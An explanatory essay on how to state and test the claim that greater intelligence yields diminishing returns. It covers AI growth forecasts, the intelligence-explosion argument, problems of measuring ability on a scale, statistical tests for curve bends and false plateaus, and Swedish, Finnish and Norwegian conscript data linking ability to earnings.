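# How to test whether greater intelligence brings diminishing returns

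## What the claim says and why forecasters dispute it

Greater intelligence brings diminishing returns if each equal increase in cognitive ability achieves less than the one before. Economists have long studied whether this happens with labour, land and capital. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether it happens with intelligence, because much in their forecasts depends on the answer. If returns fall sharply soon after the human level, AI systems far more able than any person would still achieve only somewhat more than people do.

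On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the check a day later. American productivity growth, however, stayed close to its long-run average. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour worked outside farming was 2.4 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with average growth of 2.2 per cent a year since 1947. It grew at an annualized 4.9 per cent in the third quarter alone, but the bureau's preliminary estimate for that quarter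 was 3.6 per cent, so a single quarter is weak evidence of a new trend.

Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, says that machines now settle problems that defeated mathematicians for decades, yet "the world remains much the same". He reports that the writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions, while others suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because the delayed gains can arrive once frictions ease, but there are no large gains waiting if extra intelligence achieves little.

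### What hangs on it

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. At the low end, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a paper by the growth economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) in which output is about 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. Forecasts at the high end are of "explosive growth", which the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes as world output rising by 30 per cent a year, doubling every two to three years. Between 2026 and 2040, Cowen's extra half point would raise output about 7 per cent above where it would otherwise be, while 30 per cent annual growth would multiply it almost fortyfold.

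Returns to intelligence explain only part of that gap. Cowen says his guess does not rest on pessimism about what AI models can do, and Jones and Tonetti emphasize weak links elsewhere in production.

The claim matters more directly to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more able successor. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the assumption behind this argument the proportionality thesis. It states that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. If returns to intelligence in that one task fall fast enough, progress from one generation to the next slows down.

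Few people doubt that the returns to greater intelligence diminish at some point. Forecasters disagree about where they start to diminish, how quickly they do so, and whether humans have already reached the point where more intelligence adds little.

### The terms, and three links

The marginal return to intelligence is the extra outcome gained from a small increase in cognitive ability, with other inputs held fixed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought the phrase into the AI debate in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). He gave the example of an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring another pilot, even an excellent one, helps very little. The low return comes from the shortage of planes, so the definition has to specify what happens to the other inputs.

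Returns diminish when each equal step in ability adds less to the outcome than the step before. If three successive steps add 8, 5 and 3 units of output, returns are diminishing, even though output keeps rising. A ceiling is a level of outcome that no amount of ability can exceed. Elasticity is the percentage change in an outcome for a one per cent change in an input. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, each doubling of the input raises the outcome by about 41 per cent, so returns diminish but there is no ceiling.

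"Intelligence" needs a definition too. In people, general intelligence means the common factor behind scores on varied mental tests. In AI systems, it means breadth and level of performance across many kinds of task. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses a wider definition, the ability to achieve goals. That suits the paper's economic model, but it makes success part of the definition. To find out how much intelligence helps in achieving goals, researchers need to measure it separately from success.

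Three links connect spending on an AI system to changes in the world, and returns can behave differently in each. The first is from resources, such as computing power, data and research effort, to ability. The second is from ability to performance on a task, and the third is from task performance to outcomes such as income, discoveries or output.

A student preparing for an exam passes through all three links. Suppose the syllabus has 100 topics. The student masters 40 topics in the first fifty hours of study, 20 more in the next fifty, and 10 more in the fifty after that, so the returns to study (resources to ability) halve each time. Each topic earns one mark, so the returns from knowledge to marks (ability to performance) are constant. The college admits everyone who scores 70 or more, so in the link from marks to a place (performance to outcome), only the step from 69 marks to 70 changes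 the result. The last fifty hours taught the student the fewest topics, but they raised the score from 60 to 70 and so secured the place.

People arguing about AI often switch between these links without saying so. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, observes that steady gains from adding computing power require exponentially increasing inputs. These are diminishing returns from resources to ability, and they don't show how much the ability is worth to whoever has it, just as the student's slow last fifty hours didn't show what a seventieth mark was worth. The Riemann proof is evidence about the link from ability to performance, on one kind of task. National productivity figures are at the far end of the chain, where slow adoption and a real shortage of useful things for intelligence to do would look much alike.

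### Diminishing does not mean bounded

If the student's gains went on halving, the next fifty hours would bring 5 topics and the fifty after that 2.5, and the total would creep towards 80 without reaching it. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, applied the same arithmetic to AI systems that redesign themselves. If each generation improves by only half the last change, he wrote, the system never gets beyond double its overall intelligence, even with infinitely many improvements. Set the starting ability at 1 and the first gain at 1/2, and the total is

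1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...

which approaches 2. The figure of two depends on the size of the first gain: a system whose first redesign doubled its ability would approach 3 under the same rule. The existence of a limit depends only on the halving.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered with a different series:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + ...

Here too each term is smaller than the one before, yet the sum eventually passes any number. The pair 1/3 + 1/4 comes to more than 1/2, because 1/3 is greater than 1/4. The next four terms, from 1/5 to 1/8, also come to more than 1/2, and so do the eight after those. The grouping can continue forever, with each group twice as long as the last and adding more than 1/2 to the sum.

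So evidence that gains are shrinking cannot establish a ceiling, because whether there is one depends on how fast they shrink. Yampolskiy's series passes Walsh's limit of 2 at its fourth term, but it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20. If every step takes the same effort, growth "without limit" may be of little practical use. A ceiling may also be so high that nobody ever reaches it, as Yampolskiy says of the physical limits on computation. His example of a ceiling already reached is checkers, where researchers have worked out perfect play and greater intelligence cannot improve on it.

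Each series shows how ability could grow over successive rounds of redesign under an assumed rule, so neither is evidence about AI. They also don't show what that ability would then accomplish.

### Better minds, more minds and faster minds

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of greater intelligence: a mind that does what people do but faster, a large collection of minds working together, and a mind of higher quality that can do what people in practice cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes written in 2014 for a reading group on the book, compares these to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones. The returns to each form depend on the task. According to the notes, someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find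 it only a little sooner than one.

Walsh argues that speed has its own limits, adapting an old example in which a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy is less sure. He points out that IQ tests are timed, so speed alone raises the score, and suggests that a dog with thousands of years to train might learn to play decently. Nobody can run that experiment, and the example mostly shows that intuition does little to settle the question.

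Adding more researchers raises a different difficulty. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell points out that two research teams, unlike two factories, may not produce twice as much, because they may make the same discovery and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Some work also has to happen in sequence. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test one round of improvements before starting on the next. Copies of a single AI model also tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

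Imas and colleagues model a firm in which output per worker depends on competence, which multiplies output, and on coordination, which governs how well the firm copes with size. Doubling every worker's skill doubles output at any size. With the coordination ability that the model gives its human programmers, output per worker peaks at six people, so twelve programmers produce 59.5 units in two firms of six but 57.2 in one firm. In this example, the constant returns to better minds and the eventual fall in returns to more minds both follow from the model's equations. Real AI systems may behave differently, although the paper cites measurements in which adding agents yielded roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer.

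Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that standard models of economic growth assume that having more researchers can make up for their being less capable. Because these models measure research effort in a single unit, they imply that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. His own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all from the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

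People still often cite evidence about one kind of increase to support a claim about another. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimated from lists of major advances that discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand between 1800 and 2000, and took this as a warning about superintelligence. Even if the estimate is right, it describes what happened when the world added scientists of the usual kind. Another reader replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The estimate doesn't show whether the harder problems that remain would slow a better mind as well, or whether they are exactly the ones on which a better mind has the largest advantage.

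### The main positions

Among those who expect low returns, the AI researcher François Chollet conjectures that intelligence has an optimal bound and that smart people are already fairly close to it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in many real-world tasks, such as forecasting elections, most of the remaining error is irreducible and trained people are already near the lowest achievable error. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) follows them in arguing that additional reasoning ability brings diminishing returns in real-world domains. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes alongside Chollet, thinks that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but cannot produce new facts.

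Others think the limit comes from factors other than intelligence. Amodei wants to identify the factors that become scarce once intelligence is plentiful. Jones and Tonetti expect weak links in production to restrain growth for decades. Imas and colleagues think large economic change depends on AI systems learning to coordinate with one another. Smith allows that individual minds may gain little from being smarter than people, but argues that machines could still raise productivity greatly because they can be numerous and handle vast amounts of data.

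On the other side, Yampolskiy considers it just as possible that returns will not diminish, since a system that improves itself may also get better at finding improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, expects that an AI able to use its gains to improve its own design could quickly become far more capable than people. Tadepalli estimates the strength of this feedback loop from recent data and finds a self-sustaining acceleration plausible but uncertain.

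## Stating the claim so that evidence can count against it

As it stands, the claim that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns is too vague to test. A believer can point to a benchmark score that has almost stopped rising, a doubter can point to a theorem that only the newest system could prove, and neither has to give way. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to do five things, in this order:

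1. Choose a measure of ability that does not already include success at the task.
2. Choose the outcome and the unit for it.
3. State the range of ability that the claim covers.
4. State what stays fixed as ability rises, such as time, computing power, data and equipment.
5. Write down, before seeing any results, which result would support the claim and which would refute it.

Suppose a software company wants to know whether more capable AI systems would fix more of the bugs in its product. It measures ability with a reasoning test that contains no programming, and it counts the bugs each system fixes in a week. It compares systems that score 100, 110 and 120, with the same computing budget and access to the code. If greater intelligence brings diminishing returns, the step from 110 to 120 should add fewer fixes than the step from 100 to 110. Weekly totals of 40, 60 and 70 would support the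 claim, and totals of 40, 60 and 85 would count against it.

Each choice can change the answer. If the product has only 70 faults, no system can repair more than 70, however able it is. If the company's staff can approve only 70 repairs a week, the total also stops at 70, but hiring more staff would raise it. A result for scores between 100 and 120 doesn't show what happens at 200.

Researchers have to state the prediction before they see the results, because afterward they can usually find one measure on which the gains shrink and another on which they grow. The prediction should also allow for noise, since a gain of 20 repairs followed by a gain of 19 would be little evidence of diminishing returns. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, shows one way to guard against a convenient choice of scale. It registered its plan in advance and repeated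 its analysis on two alternative capability scales, and two of the effects it tested kept the same direction on both.

### Ability has no natural unit

The company's prediction assumes that the step from 100 to 110 is as large as the step from 110 to 120. Nobody can check this as they would with lengths, by holding the same ruler against both, because there is no equivalent tool for measuring ability.

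*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies a standard classification of scales to this problem. An ordinal scale ranks cases but does not fix how far apart they are, so researchers can stretch or squeeze it in any way that keeps the order. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also fixes the relative distances between cases, so researchers can choose only the zero point and the size of the unit.

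IQ scores look evenly spaced because test makers assign them to fit a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are equal because of that decision. Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against one another, have a more concrete meaning, since each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. Even so, the pattern of improvement depends on which measure is used, because a chess program that gains 400 points every decade improves steadily in Elo but exponentially in odds.

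The choice of scale can decide a study's result. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) re-examined the finding that the gap between black and white American children's reading scores widens in the first years of school. Some scales that kept every child's rank showed no widening, while others doubled the widening on the published scale. Bond and Lang explain this with an imagined test that gives one point each for reading and writing English, reading and writing Latin, and conversing fluently in Latin, though hardly anyone would say that these three skills are worth the same.

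AI benchmarks have the same problem. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 by definition. Choosing other numbers for those two models would shift or stretch the whole index evenly and could not turn a straight line into a curve. The assumption underneath the index matters more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who developed the method, assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

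score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise. On the resulting scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line. But anyone can replace C with e^C, rewrite the formula to match, and predict the same benchmark scores. On the new scale, the best models improve by about 73 per cent a year, which is exponential growth. The benchmark scores fit both descriptions, so we cannot use them to tell which is right.

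### A worked example

Three AI systems attempt the same 100 problems.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 50 | 90 | 98 |
| Errors | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Odds of success | 1 | 9 | 49 |

The gains shrink from 40 percentage points to 8. Errors fall by a factor of five each time. The odds of success (problems solved divided by errors) rise by 8 and then by 40.

All three descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on what the work is for. If each error costs $100 to fix, moving from A to B saves $4,000 per hundred problems, while moving from B to C saves only $800. If the work is a chain of steps in which one failure stops everything, the odds of success matter more, because they equal the average number of steps completed before the first failure, if failures are independent. So a researcher first needs to choose which outcome to measure, by asking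 what somebody wants from the system.

The choice of ability scale can also change whether returns appear to diminish. Suppose the outcome is the number of problems solved, and systems A, B and C score 100, 110 and 120 on a separate test of ability. Each point of ability then brings 4 more solved problems between A and B, but only 0.8 between B and C, so the curve is concave (it flattens as it rises). Suppose another test ranks the systems in the same order but gives them 100, 140 and 145. Each point then brings 1 more solved problem between A and B, and 1.6 between B and C, so the curve is convex (it steepens). If both tests only rank the systems, neither shape is the true one.

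### What survives a change of scale

On a graph of outcome against ability, changing the ability scale while preserving order moves the points sideways without changing their order or height. If C is more able than B and solves more problems, that remains true on every such scale, so whether the outcome still rises does not depend on the unit of ability.

The height of a ceiling does not depend on the scale used to measure ability. If no system can solve more than 100 problems, that remains true however the systems are scored for ability. But the distance to the ceiling in units of ability does depend on the scale, because a researcher can compress an infinite scale into a finite range. The claim that ten more points of ability will reach the ceiling therefore means little unless a point has a meaning independent of the choice of scale.

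Changing the ability scores also leaves comparisons between two domains unchanged, because those comparisons don't use the scores. Suppose the same three systems write programs that handle 100, 200 and 400 requests a second. Moving from A to B adds 40 solved problems and 100 requests a second, or 0.4 problems for each added request a second. Moving from B to C adds 8 problems and 200 requests a second, or 0.04 problems for each. Problem-solving therefore flattens relative to programming.

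The general proof comes from the economics of risk. Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, sets out a theorem for comparing how strongly two people dislike risk, and the mathematics applies to any two smooth rising curves, f and g. Curve f is more concave than g if f = ρ(g), where ρ is a rising, concave function. Equivalently, −f″/f′ is at least as large as −g″/g′ at every point, where ′ marks a curve's slope and ″ marks the rate at which the slope changes.

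Now rescale ability by writing the old score x as h(z), where z is the new score and h is any smooth rising function. The curvature of f becomes

h′ × (−f″/f′) − h″/h′

and the curvature of g changes in the same way. The last term can make either curve switch from concave to convex, which is the whole difficulty with ability scales. But it is identical for f and g, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the more concave curve stays the more concave one. Sometimes neither curve is more concave throughout, and then the theorem gives no ranking.

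This protection covers only changes to the ability scale. Changing the unit of the outcome can still reverse a comparison. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour and from 60 to 70 are equal steps in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14. They build on Loftus (1978), who warned psychologists in *On interpretation of interactions* that a difference between two effects may disappear on a different outcome scale. However, no order-preserving change to the outcome scale can remove a crossover, as when one system does better than another in the first domain and worse in the second.

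### Four ways round the difficulty

Researchers can give ability a unit by anchoring it to something that already has one, such as hours, money or years of schooling. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each test score with the average education that children with that score eventually completed. Once they had also corrected for errors in the test scores, the black-white gap, which had seemed to grow rapidly, was roughly constant. Economists have similarly anchored conscripts' test scores to later earnings. For AI, Ho and colleagues related their capability index to the time horizon. This is the length of task a system completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. One year's gain of 0.55 units on the index multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so linear growth on the index is exponential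 growth in the time horizon.

Anchoring assumes that equal steps in the anchor are equal for the purpose at hand, for instance that a tenth year of schooling counts as much as a sixteenth. It also makes the relation between ability and the anchor linear by construction. If a researcher defines ability by earnings, constant returns in earnings follow from the definition, so the test has to use a different outcome.

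When the best possible result is known, researchers can measure how far each performer falls short of it instead of using an ability scale. Suppose the shortest delivery route through a city is 100 kilometres, a good human planner finds one of 104, and an AI system finds one of 101. A future system can save at most one more kilometre. This shows how much room for improvement is left, which is often what people arguing about diminishing returns most want to know. The method works only if the optimum is correct and the shortfall is measured in a unit that matters. Benchmarks often fail the first condition because some of their questions contain errors. If two of the 100 problems in the worked example had wrong answers in the marking key, System C would already have reached the ceiling with 98.

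An exchange rate expresses a difference in ability as the amount of some other resource that makes up for it. The researcher gives the weaker performer more time, more helpers or a material advantage, as in a chess handicap, until the two perform equally well. If System A needs twice as long to match B, but B needs ten times as long to match C, the gap between B and C is larger when measured in time. Ho and colleagues measured improvements in training methods in computing power. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, although the plausible range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold.

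An exchange rate between ability and a substitute, such as time, depends on the value of both. If lower ability makes a task take ten times as long, the gap in ability may be large, or extra time may be nearly useless for that task. Sometimes no amount of the substitute is enough, so the exchange rate can't measure the ability. Tadepalli suspects this is true of first-year students replacing a leading AI researcher. A measure with convenient units can also measure something other than intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that some recent models of self-improving AI avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by tracking how efficiently a system uses its computing power. He points out that they therefore describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the supply of labour, and that an explosion in intelligence has still to be modelled.

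The theorem explains why comparing domains requires no unit of ability. The comparison suits claims like that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect trained people to be near the limit in forecasting elections but not in every field. It assumes that the same systems took part in both domains under the same conditions, and that both outcomes are measured in units somebody cares about. It can show that returns flatten sooner in forecasting than in engineering, but not whether returns in engineering are diminishing.

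### Testing for a bend

Once the scales are settled, the usual statistical test fits a quadratic curve, y = a + bx + cx², where x is ability and y is the outcome. If c is reliably below zero, the curve flattens on the chosen scale. But a quadratic with a negative c must eventually turn downwards, even if the outcome never does. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, showed that in realistic conditions the quadratic test can indicate a reversal every time when the true relation is y = log(x), which never stops rising. A significant quadratic term is therefore poor evidence that, beyond some point, greater intelligence makes outcomes worse for people or machines.

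Simonsohn proposes testing for a reversal by fitting one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. A reversal counts as real only if the two slopes have opposite signs and each is statistically significant. His procedure places the break where it gives more data to the weaker of the two lines, which makes a true reversal easier to detect. A reader found that the test gave false alarms about 20 per cent of the time in a case with much noisier data on one side of the break. Simonsohn corrected this by using standard errors that allow for uneven noise. The test is also useful here because a true reversal is one of the few bends that no order-preserving change to the ability scale can remove.

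Splines, which join short curves smoothly end to end, are better for showing what the data look like but weaker as tests, because the researcher decides how much to smooth, and one setting may produce a hump that another removes.

Segmented regression fits straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and estimates where the breakpoint lies. It will estimate a breakpoint even when the true relationship is a smooth curve with no threshold, so the estimate alone can't support a claim such as "IQ stops mattering above 120". Ho and colleagues tested a related method on simulated AI progress that never changed pace, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. On the real data, the method found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Because false alarms were so common in the simulations, that finding needs support from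 other evidence.

### How false plateaus arise

Even a bend that passes these tests may come from the measuring instrument. Czerwiński, Konarski and Atroszko (2025), in *Lack of measurement invariance in mental health assessment across intelligence levels*, studied intelligence and depression in 8,474 Americans. In both a quadratic and a segmented model, depression scores fell with higher IQ up to about 132 for men and 126 for women, then rose slightly. The researchers then checked the questionnaire and found that most of its questions tracked depression less closely among more intelligent respondents. They concluded that neither the bend nor its absence would be reliable evidence, because scores at different levels of intelligence were not comparable.

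Their study also shows why a small effect is hard to interpret. The quadratic term explained only an extra 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of the variation in depression. The researchers argue that a bend near the top affects few people, so it can add little to the variation explained even if it matters a great deal to those few.

The most familiar source of a false plateau is a limit on the outcome measure. If an exam stops at 100 marks, students who could have earned 120 and 150 get the same score. Similarly, Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used Finnish data in which the statistics office had replaced every wage in the top 1 per cent with the median for that group, which could flatten the curve among the highest earners. A limit on the ability test instead makes the curve seem to jump at the end, because people of very different ability share the top score and their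 outcomes are averaged together.

Restricted range can hide a real effect, because achievement rises little across a narrow range of ability even when it is still rising. Professional physicists, for example, are all highly able, so differences in luck, health and funding can easily hide the effect of ability in a study of them. The researcher may find no correlation and mistake this for a plateau.

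Random error in the ability scores also flattens the curve. Some people with top scores were lucky, and their later results reflect their lower true ability. If error is the same at all levels, it can weaken the whole relation without changing its shape. But many tests have few very hard questions, so they measure the most able people least accurately, which flattens the top of the curve most.

Selection can hide the effect of ability completely. A firm might hire anyone whose test score and years of experience together pass a certain mark. Among the people it hires, those with low scores will tend to have the most experience. If experience helps as much as ability, high and low scorers will perform about equally well. The firm may then decide the test is useless, even though scores would predict performance well among all applicants.

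Four changes each remove one of these faults: a harder test, uncapped records, repeated measurement, and a sample that includes the people who were turned away. If a plateau persists after all four, the case for it is much stronger.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The predictions below assume that the researcher has already fixed the ability scale, the outcome and the other inputs.

| Hypothesis | Result it predicts | Result that would count against it |
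|---|---|---|
| Returns hold steady or rise | Equal steps in ability add equal or growing amounts to the outcome | The amounts shrink |
| Returns diminish without a ceiling | The amounts shrink, but the outcome keeps rising | The amounts hold steady or grow, or the outcome stops at a known optimum |
| The best people are already near the ceiling | Much abler systems barely outperform them | Abler systems outperform them by a wide margin |
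| Too much ability does harm | The outcome falls at high levels of ability | The outcome rises or stays level throughout the range |
| Another input is scarce | The outcome is flat, then rises with ability once that input increases | The outcome stays flat after the input increases |
| Returns depend on the domain | For the same systems, one outcome flattens relative to another | Plotted against each other, the outcomes form a straight line |
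| The plateau comes from faulty measurement | It disappears with a harder test, uncapped records or an unselected sample | It remains after all of these changes |

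## Ability and success in whole populations

For decades, Sweden, Finland and Norway tested the reasoning of most young men when they were called up for military service. Government registers show what those men earned in middle age. Few other records cover so many people across such a wide range of ability, so these are well suited to testing for diminishing returns. Two teams have used them to study the highest earners and reached opposite results.

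### Sweden against its neighbours

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied Swedish men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003. From 670,203 men, they kept the 59,387 who were born in Sweden, had taken the compulsory test at 18 or 19, and had a complete record of eleven working years centred on age 40. The test is scored from 1 to 9, in steps of roughly half a standard deviation.

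Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. They earned twice as much as the next 2 per cent, according to Linköping University (2023), where the lead author works. Average ability also levelled off, though less clearly, among men in the most prestigious occupations.

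Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, asked the same question in Finland and Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each country. They found that men in the top percentile of earnings scored on average one standard deviation above median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation above the bottom percentile. Average ability rose fastest among the highest earners, whereas the Swedish curve was flat or falling in that range.

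An earlier note by Terviö gives more detail on Finland. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves are very similar: average ability is roughly flat up to the 40th percentile of earnings and then climbs. Near the top, the share of Finnish men with the highest possible test score keeps growing with earnings and reaches 29 per cent in the top percentile, while in Sweden that share is flat above the 90th percentile and falls steeply above the 97th. The capping of the highest Finnish wages affects almost 90 per cent of the wage records in the top percentile and should have flattened the Finnish curve, which makes the contrast more striking.

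Chance is an unlikely explanation. The Swedish top 1 per cent contains about 590 men, enough to estimate their average ability to within about a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Average ability among the rich is a different question

Both teams sorted men by income and then averaged ability at each income level. This shows what one could infer about a man's ability from his pay. It does not show the return to ability, which is how much more people earn, on average, if they are more able. Terviö calls sorting by income the "flipped axis", because economists usually put ability on the horizontal axis and earnings on the vertical one.

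The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose a country has 1,000 people of ordinary ability and 100 of high ability, and it has three kinds of job.

| Job | Ordinary people who hold it | Highly able people who hold it | Share of holders who are highly able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top job, paying €120,000 | 10 | 3 | 23% |
| Good job, paying €60,000 | 100 | 60 | 38% |
| Other job, paying €30,000 | 890 | 37 | 4% |

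Average ability is lower in the top jobs than in the good jobs, much as in Sweden. Yet a highly able person is three times as likely as an ordinary person to get a top job, and earns €50,700 on average, compared with €33,900 for an ordinary person. Ordinary people fill most of the top jobs because they outnumber highly able people ten to one.

Keuschnigg and colleagues had predicted a plateau for a similar reason. They expected family resources and luck to matter more than ability at the top, with early lucky breaks growing into large differences in pay. They drew on a model by Denrell and Liu (2012), in which success makes further success more likely. Extremely skilled people are rare in the model, and luck can't help them much because they would have succeeded anyway. The most successful group is therefore mostly moderately skilled people who were lucky early on.

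The blogger persistentruminator, in *IQ & Income*, accepts that the axis matters but thinks a plateau would still suggest diminishing returns, because if very high ability raised earnings a great deal, more of the top earners would have it. This is partly right. If men at the 90th and 99th percentiles of earnings have the same mix of abilities, then among men who have got that far, the abler ones are no more likely to go further, which would be a real limit on the benefit of ability. But the chance of reaching the top tenth might still keep rising with ability, and then average income would too.

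### One model, three curves

Even a model with no bend in it can produce a flattening curve, a steepening one, or both. Suppose that ability and the logarithm of income each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4. Measure both in standard deviations from their means, and call them A and Y. The relation is then a straight line in both directions:

average A at a given Y = 0.4 × Y

average Y at a given A = 0.4 × A

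To turn Y into money, suppose that the median income is €30,000 and that one standard deviation of log income is 0.5. Income is then 30,000 × e^(0.5Y), and average income at a given ability is

30,000 × e^(0.2A + 0.105)

The 0.2 is 0.5 × 0.4. The 0.105 is included because incomes vary among people of equal ability, and a few very high incomes raise the average above the median.

| What the graph shows | Points along the horizontal axis | Height of the curve | Shape |
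|---|---|---|---|
| Average ability by income | €30,000, €60,000, €90,000, €120,000 | 0, 0.55, 0.88, 1.11 standard deviations | Flattens |
| Average ability by income rank | 97th, 98th, 99th, 100th percentile | 0.73, 0.78, 0.87, 1.07 standard deviations | Steepens |
| Average income by ability | 0, 1, 2, 3 standard deviations | €33,300, €40,700, €49,700, €60,700 | Steepens |

The first curve flattens because, as income rises, each equal increase in money adds less to its logarithm. Going from €30,000 to €60,000 doubles a person's income, while going from €90,000 to €120,000 raises it by a third. The second curve steepens because the top percentile covers a huge range of incomes, whereas people in neighbouring percentiles near the middle earn almost the same. The step into the top percentile is about twenty times as large as a step near the median.

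Only the third curve measures returns, and in this model each standard deviation of ability raises average income by the same 22 per cent. Returns therefore do not diminish on either scale. They are constant if the outcome is log income and rising if it is income in euros.

The model fits the Finnish data well in the upper half. It predicts an average ability rank of about 78 out of 100 for men in the top percentile of earnings, about 65 for men at the 90th percentile and about 60 for men at the 80th. Terviö gives 80, 68 and 60. The model also predicts an ability gap of 1.07 standard deviations between top and median earners, which is close to the gap of one standard deviation in Finland and Norway.

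The model fails for low earners. Because it is symmetrical, it puts the lowest earners 1.07 standard deviations below the median earner, about twice the gap that Bratsberg and colleagues found. It also predicts that average ability will rise by about 0.4 standard deviations between the 10th and 40th percentiles of earnings, where the Finnish curve is nearly flat.

Terviö guesses that many men with very low recorded earnings could have earned much more. Some were unable to work, and others had moved abroad without telling the authorities. Such men come from every level of ability, so they pull the average ability of the lowest earners towards the middle. Lindqvist and Vestman (2009) offer another reason in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*. Among Swedish conscripts whom psychologists had also interviewed, they found that men with long spells of unemployment or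 very low earnings lacked noncognitive ability (traits such as emotional stability) rather than cognitive ability.

When Terviö sorted Finnish men by ability rather than by earnings, the problem at the bottom disappeared, and average earnings rank rose at every level of ability. The line was almost straight from the 15th percentile of ability to the 90th and slightly steeper above that. The steepening was more visible when earnings were measured in euros. This direct evidence shows no sign of diminishing returns in Finnish men's earnings.

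The model does not explain the plateau in Sweden. On its first curve, average ability keeps rising with income, though more and more slowly, since every doubling of income adds another 0.55 standard deviations. It also predicts that the top 1 per cent of earners will score about 0.24 standard deviations above the next 2 per cent, whereas the Swedish top 1 per cent scored slightly lower. The flipped axis explains why a plateau of this kind is weak evidence about returns, but not why Sweden has one and its neighbours do not.

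### Why Sweden might differ

One possible explanation is the definition of income. The Swedish study measures wages, but business owners can often take their income as dividends or capital gains instead. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that Swedish men who scored one standard deviation higher in ability had about 22 per cent more labour earnings and about 80 per cent more capital income (about 0.2 and almost 0.6 more in logarithms). If many of the ablest rich Swedes take little of their income as wages, a ranking by wages would put them too low. Terviö suspects something similar, although leaving business income out of the Finnish earnings measure made little difference.

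The tests also differed in that Sweden tested men before service began, including some who never served, while Finland tested conscripts in their first weeks of service. Men who did not want to serve may have tried less hard on the test, and if such men were unusually common among Sweden's future top earners, their scores would lower that group's average. But more than 85 per cent of Finland's top earners served and took the test, so including the rest would flatten the Finnish curve only if their scores were extraordinarily low.

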